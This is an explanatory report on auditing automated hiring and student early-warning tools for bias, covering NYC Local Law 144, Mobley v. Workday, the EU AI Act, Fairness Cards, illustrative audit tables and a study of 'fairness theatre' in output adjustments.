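Since July 5, 2023, New York City employers have needed an independent audit, no more than a year old, before using an automated tool for hiring or promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates selection rates (or scoring rates, for tools that give scores) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The employer posts these on its website with the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the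 data and the date of the audit.

The rule for Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of its worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women get an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would comply with the law by publishing it, and could keep using the tool. The rule also doesn't require a margin of error, even though the groups in that example are small and the ratio compares 3 of 12 Asian women with 12 of 16 Hispanic men.

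Auditors may pool records from many employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own data, but a first-time user can rely entirely on other companies' data. The rule does not require separate figures for each employer or job, so the published ratio can hide an adverse impact in particular jobs, as pooling did at pymetrics.

The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a screening score and an interview mark equal weight could argue that the tool needs no audit.

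This makes enforcement difficult, because an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt posts nothing, just like an employer with no tool. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

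Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). In its November note *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the city agency, which has a new commissioner and a larger budget and lists algorithmic decisions among its targets. But stricter enforcement would mainly produce more audits. The city's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists a missing audit, summary or notice as grounds for complaint, but not a bad result.

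### American law after Executive Order 14281

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot amend a statute, and Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act still contains its disparate-impact provisions. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, sees them as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening. The order and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines therefore leave more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

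Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The most closely watched private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company in 2023 after employers that used its products turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves, according to Human Resources Director's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. In June 2026 she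 also refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

The parties now dispute the unit of analysis. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings of November 10. Workday argues that a court could judge its role only job by job, because each customer switches on and configures the features and makes its own decisions. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. The court has not yet accepted any of these arguments and will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

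Workday also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows little about bias, because most applicants everywhere get rejection or silence. Comparing rates would be informative, and an auditor with the records could check whether the gap in rates between groups differs between employers with the feature on and those with it off, ideally for similar jobs.

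### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes as high-risk any system that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also document how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts and, where appropriate, tell customers how the system performs for particular groups. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and candidates about it.

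The start date for these duties is less clear. The Act originally set it as August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act's criteria for high-risk systems for emphasising health and safety over bias. This criticism applies less to hiring tools, which the Act explicitly lists as high-risk. But the Act does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap, so two providers could document very different figures and both comply.

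| Rule | Figures required | Place for distribution-level evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | Auditors may add it, because the listed figures are a minimum. If a tool sorts people into categories, the rule requires rates for each category, which could reveal part of the distribution. |
| Title VII | None fixed, but a plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | Useful if it shows who lost an opportunity. A score gap that changed no decision would prove little. |
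| EU AI Act | None fixed, but providers must document their tests for discriminatory impacts | Broad enough to include it, but it does not demand any particular distribution measure. |

### Fairness Cards

Readers can learn little from a results table unless they know how the auditor produced it. Vladimirova and colleagues, who reached opposite verdicts on Qwen for different kinds of text, designed the Fairness Card to record the auditor's choices. It has eight mandatory fields. The last column shows example entries for an invented language model that screens CVs.

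| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Version, date of training data, how customers use it, and differences between the model and the finished product | Version 2.3; each customer adds its own prompt |
| Intended use | Users, high-risk settings and excluded uses | Shortlisting for office jobs, never dismissals |
| Harms | Which harms count, and from whose perspective | Lost interviews and abusive summaries, as applicants see them |
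| Groups | Traits, how the auditor identified them, and at least the main pairwise combinations | Sex and race, as stated by applicants |
| Test procedure | Prompts, rewordings, paired changes, randomness settings, repeated runs, refusals, and any data withheld | 20 customer prompts with 1,000 paired CVs each; refusals counted separately |
| Measures and limits | Formulas, the judge or scoring guide, and the reason for each pass mark | An impact ratio below 0.8 at any job triggers a review |
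| Repairs and side effects | What the developer changed and what it cost | An instruction to ignore names; accuracy before and after |
| Monitoring | Checks after release, user reports and a record of updates | The same test after every model update |

An academic paper can use a shorter card covering the model version, groups, test procedure, scoring and uncertainty. A commercial card also has to describe the finished product, including its refusal policy and monitoring plan. A company that can't release its data should state why, who had access, and how the restrictions limit the results.

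Vladimirova and colleagues designed the card for generative systems and acknowledge that it does not directly address lost jobs or credit. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore add the unit of analysis, the cut-offs used and the resulting outcomes to the card.

They also discuss the objection that a standard form encourages box-ticking. They answer that the card standardises disclosure and leaves people free to disagree about what is fair. This only partly meets the objection, because a card can report the one prompt a company tested and omit nine others that it tried and dropped. Only a dated plan, published or lodged with a third party before testing, would reveal that.

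### A model results table

The table below reports an invented audit of the same CV screener. Groups A and B each sent 6,000 applications to 40 jobs, and the tool recommends everyone who scores above 50 out of 100. Decision-level figures come first because they are easiest to compare with legal standards and other audits.

| Part | Measure | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Selection rates | A 50%, B 46% | 1.3 points either way for each |
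| | Impact ratio for B | 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Units | Jobs with an adverse impact on B | 4 of 30 tested | 10 other jobs too small to test |
| | Average gap at those four jobs, which received 18% of B's applications | 20 points | 16 to 24, and probably exaggerated because the auditor picked the worst jobs |
| Scores | Wasserstein-1 distance (average gap over all cut-offs) | 3 points, all against B | Below 1.1 points in 95% of shuffles |
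| | Impact ratio if a customer raises the cut-off to 70 | 0.70 (20% and 14%) | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Contexts | Average gap when only the name changes, over 20 prompts | 1 point against B | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| | Standard deviation of that gap between prompts | 3 points; the gap favours B in 7 prompts | 2.2 to 4.5 |
| Tails | Impact ratio at the cut-off that admits 1% of A | 0.50 (60 and 30 people) | 0.32 to 0.77 |
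| | Abusive summaries | None in 3,000 for each group | Rates up to 0.1% remain possible |
| Missing data | Further applicants whose group is unknown | 1,500 | Left out of all group figures |

A buyer who read only the impact ratio of 0.92 would approve the tool, but the rest of the table shows where to look further. If both groups applied to each job in the same proportions, the four flagged jobs account for 3.6 points of the 4-point gap (18 percent of 20 points). Changing the name has little effect on average, so most of the gap probably comes from something else in the applications. A customer that interviews only people who score above 70 has a problem, even though a customer that uses the standard cut-off may not.

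The intervals are calculated as if applications were independent. If many people applied more than once, the auditor should resample applicants rather than individual applications, which would usually widen the intervals.

### What a buyer can do after a bad result

Changing the cut-off is the easiest response. In the example, lowering it from 70 to 50 raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.92 but also raises the number of recommendations from 2,040 to 5,760. An employer that can interview only 2,000 people would need another way to choose among those recommended, and that method could recreate the gap.

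Adjusting the outputs means changing scores or decisions after the system has produced them, often by using a different cut-off for each group. This is usually unlawful for American employers. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Raman and colleagues note that in Europe, a customer that substantially modifies a system may take on a provider's duties as well as its own.

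Restricting use suits a problem confined to a few units. In the example, the employer could stop using the tool for the four flagged jobs and keep it for the rest, with closer checks on the ten jobs too small to test. The vendor would then have to find out what those four jobs have in common.

Buyers have the most power to demand changes before they sign a contract. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, told Human Resources Director that contracts should require selection rates for each position and group. She also advises employers to advance a small random sample of applicants the tool would have rejected, and to link screening records to later job performance. If those applicants perform as well as the ones the tool selected, it is turning away good people for no benefit.

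That experiment would have to be fairly large. If 70 percent of recommended hires succeed and 60 percent of the others would, an employer needs about 350 hires in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few employers could do this alone, but a vendor could combine results from many customers that use the same model for similar jobs.

If the tool can't predict performance or the vendor won't repair a serious gap, the employer should stop using it and audit whatever replaces it, including human recruiters, who can also discriminate.

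### Fairness theatre at an Ontario college

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when a buyer can only adjust a system's outputs. The study examined early-warning systems, which colleges use to find new students who may drop out. Advisors contact the students the system flags, so a struggling student it misses never appears on their list. A successful student flagged by mistake takes up an advisor's time and may feel stigmatised.

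The researchers had records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's live system, so they built a replica of the same general type. They treated the replica as closed and applied six published methods for making its results fairer, adapting some to work without access to the model. They set up each method on one part of the data and measured its effect on 42,138 other students.

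The table shows the results for residency. The second column is the difference between the shares of domestic and international students who the system predicted would succeed.

| Method | Gap in predicted success | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 16.0 points | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| GetFair: tunes one cut-off for everyone | 12.2 | 49.9% | 56.4% |
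| Decoupled classifiers: recalibrate scores for each group | 16.0 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option: changes borderline decisions by group | 20.8 | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| MBS: reverses decisions with a high estimated bias | 15.6 | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation: changes decisions that seem to depend on group | 20.0 | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| GBCP: sets cut-offs so that about half of each group passes | 3.4 | 16.4% | 8.7% |

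Two methods widened the gap because, as implemented, they treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for a larger share of them. All 706 predictions that bias mitigation changed were for international students. When the researchers set the reject-option method to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap narrowed to 8.6 points, but the method missed 49.9 percent of struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed nothing under the same setting.

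McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures on a dashboard without improving the burden of errors on students. Their clearest example is MBS (Modification with Bias Scores) applied to gender:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 87.8% | 96.3% | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Successful students correctly predicted | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
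| Struggling students missed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The gap in each row shrank, so the system became fairer on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it missed far more struggling students of both sexes, because the method closed the gaps by predicting success for almost everyone. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of the 4,842 changed predictions removed a struggling student from the advisors' list. The others removed successful students who had been wrongly flagged.

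GBCP (group-balanced conformal prediction) had the opposite effect. It found most of the struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues describe this as equalising harm, which is too harsh if the help is cheap. A college that emails flagged students about free tutoring might accept many needless flags to miss fewer struggling students.

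The residency gap is also a doubtful target. The published rates imply that about 84 percent of international students and 66 percent of domestic students succeeded, a difference of 18 or 19 points. The unadjusted system predicted a slightly smaller gap, of 16 points. Equalising its predictions across the two groups would have made them less accurate without changing how many students in either group needed help.

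Students in the "unknown gender" category, which included non-binary students and those with missing data, did worst under most methods. The unadjusted system correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 students in this category who succeeded (67 percent). With so few students, the disadvantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The study covers one college and uses a replica that may make different errors from the vendor's system, so the exact rates will not apply elsewhere. The college also counts transfers as failures, and the researchers had no record of which students received help. But the arithmetic behind the MBS result does not depend on these details. Any institution can shrink the gaps between groups by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. A buyer who adjusts outputs should therefore report the gaps along with each group's error rates and the number of people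 flagged before and after the adjustment.

### The costs of reporting more

The contextual test in the model table takes 40,000 queries, because it runs 1,000 pairs of CVs under each of 20 prompts. Someone also has to collect group labels, read the flagged summaries and pay the auditor. A small employer that builds its own tool has to bear the whole expense, while a vendor can spread it over its customers. Raman and colleagues want disclosure rules to avoid overburdening smaller companies, and warn that transparency can do harm if it exposes sensitive information. A table that breaks down the applicants for a single job by rare combinations of traits could identify individuals, so the auditor may have to withhold results for the smallest groups and state how many groups were left out.

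A longer report also gives a company more figures to choose from. Suppose a biased system has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test. If the company runs ten independent tests, the system has a 97 percent chance of passing at least one, and the company can advertise that result. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that audit firms have a reason to choose convenient measures because the company under audit pays them, and that usually nobody has to fix the problems an audit finds. A critic of the company can likewise quote the one bad figure from a long and mostly reassuring table. Deciding on the measures, their order and the headline figure in advance makes both kinds of selective quotation harder.

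The same essay proposes thresholds that trigger a duty to explain. For example, a company could not deploy a system with a false positive rate more than 20 percent higher for one group unless it justified the decision in writing. An auditor can similarly set a limit, a response and a responsible person for each main measure before testing begins. This takes little effort and prevents a company from deciding after the fact that an awkward result was unimportant.

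Companies have a legal reason to resist reporting results for each job, because a table showing adverse impact in four jobs would be useful to a plaintiff. Some will prefer to report a pooled figure or to skip the audit. Requiring job-level results from every company would remove the advantage of not checking each job, but it would also produce many unreliable ratios from small employers unless the rule set a minimum sample size.

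Most applicants need a short statement about the job they want, such as "For this job, the tool recommended 50 of every 100 applicants from group A and 30 of every 100 from group B. We have stopped using it while the vendor investigates." They will have no use for a Wasserstein distance or a standard deviation between prompts, so those can follow in the full table for regulators, researchers and lawyers. An employer that has only a pooled audit from its vendor could not give the rates for a single job.
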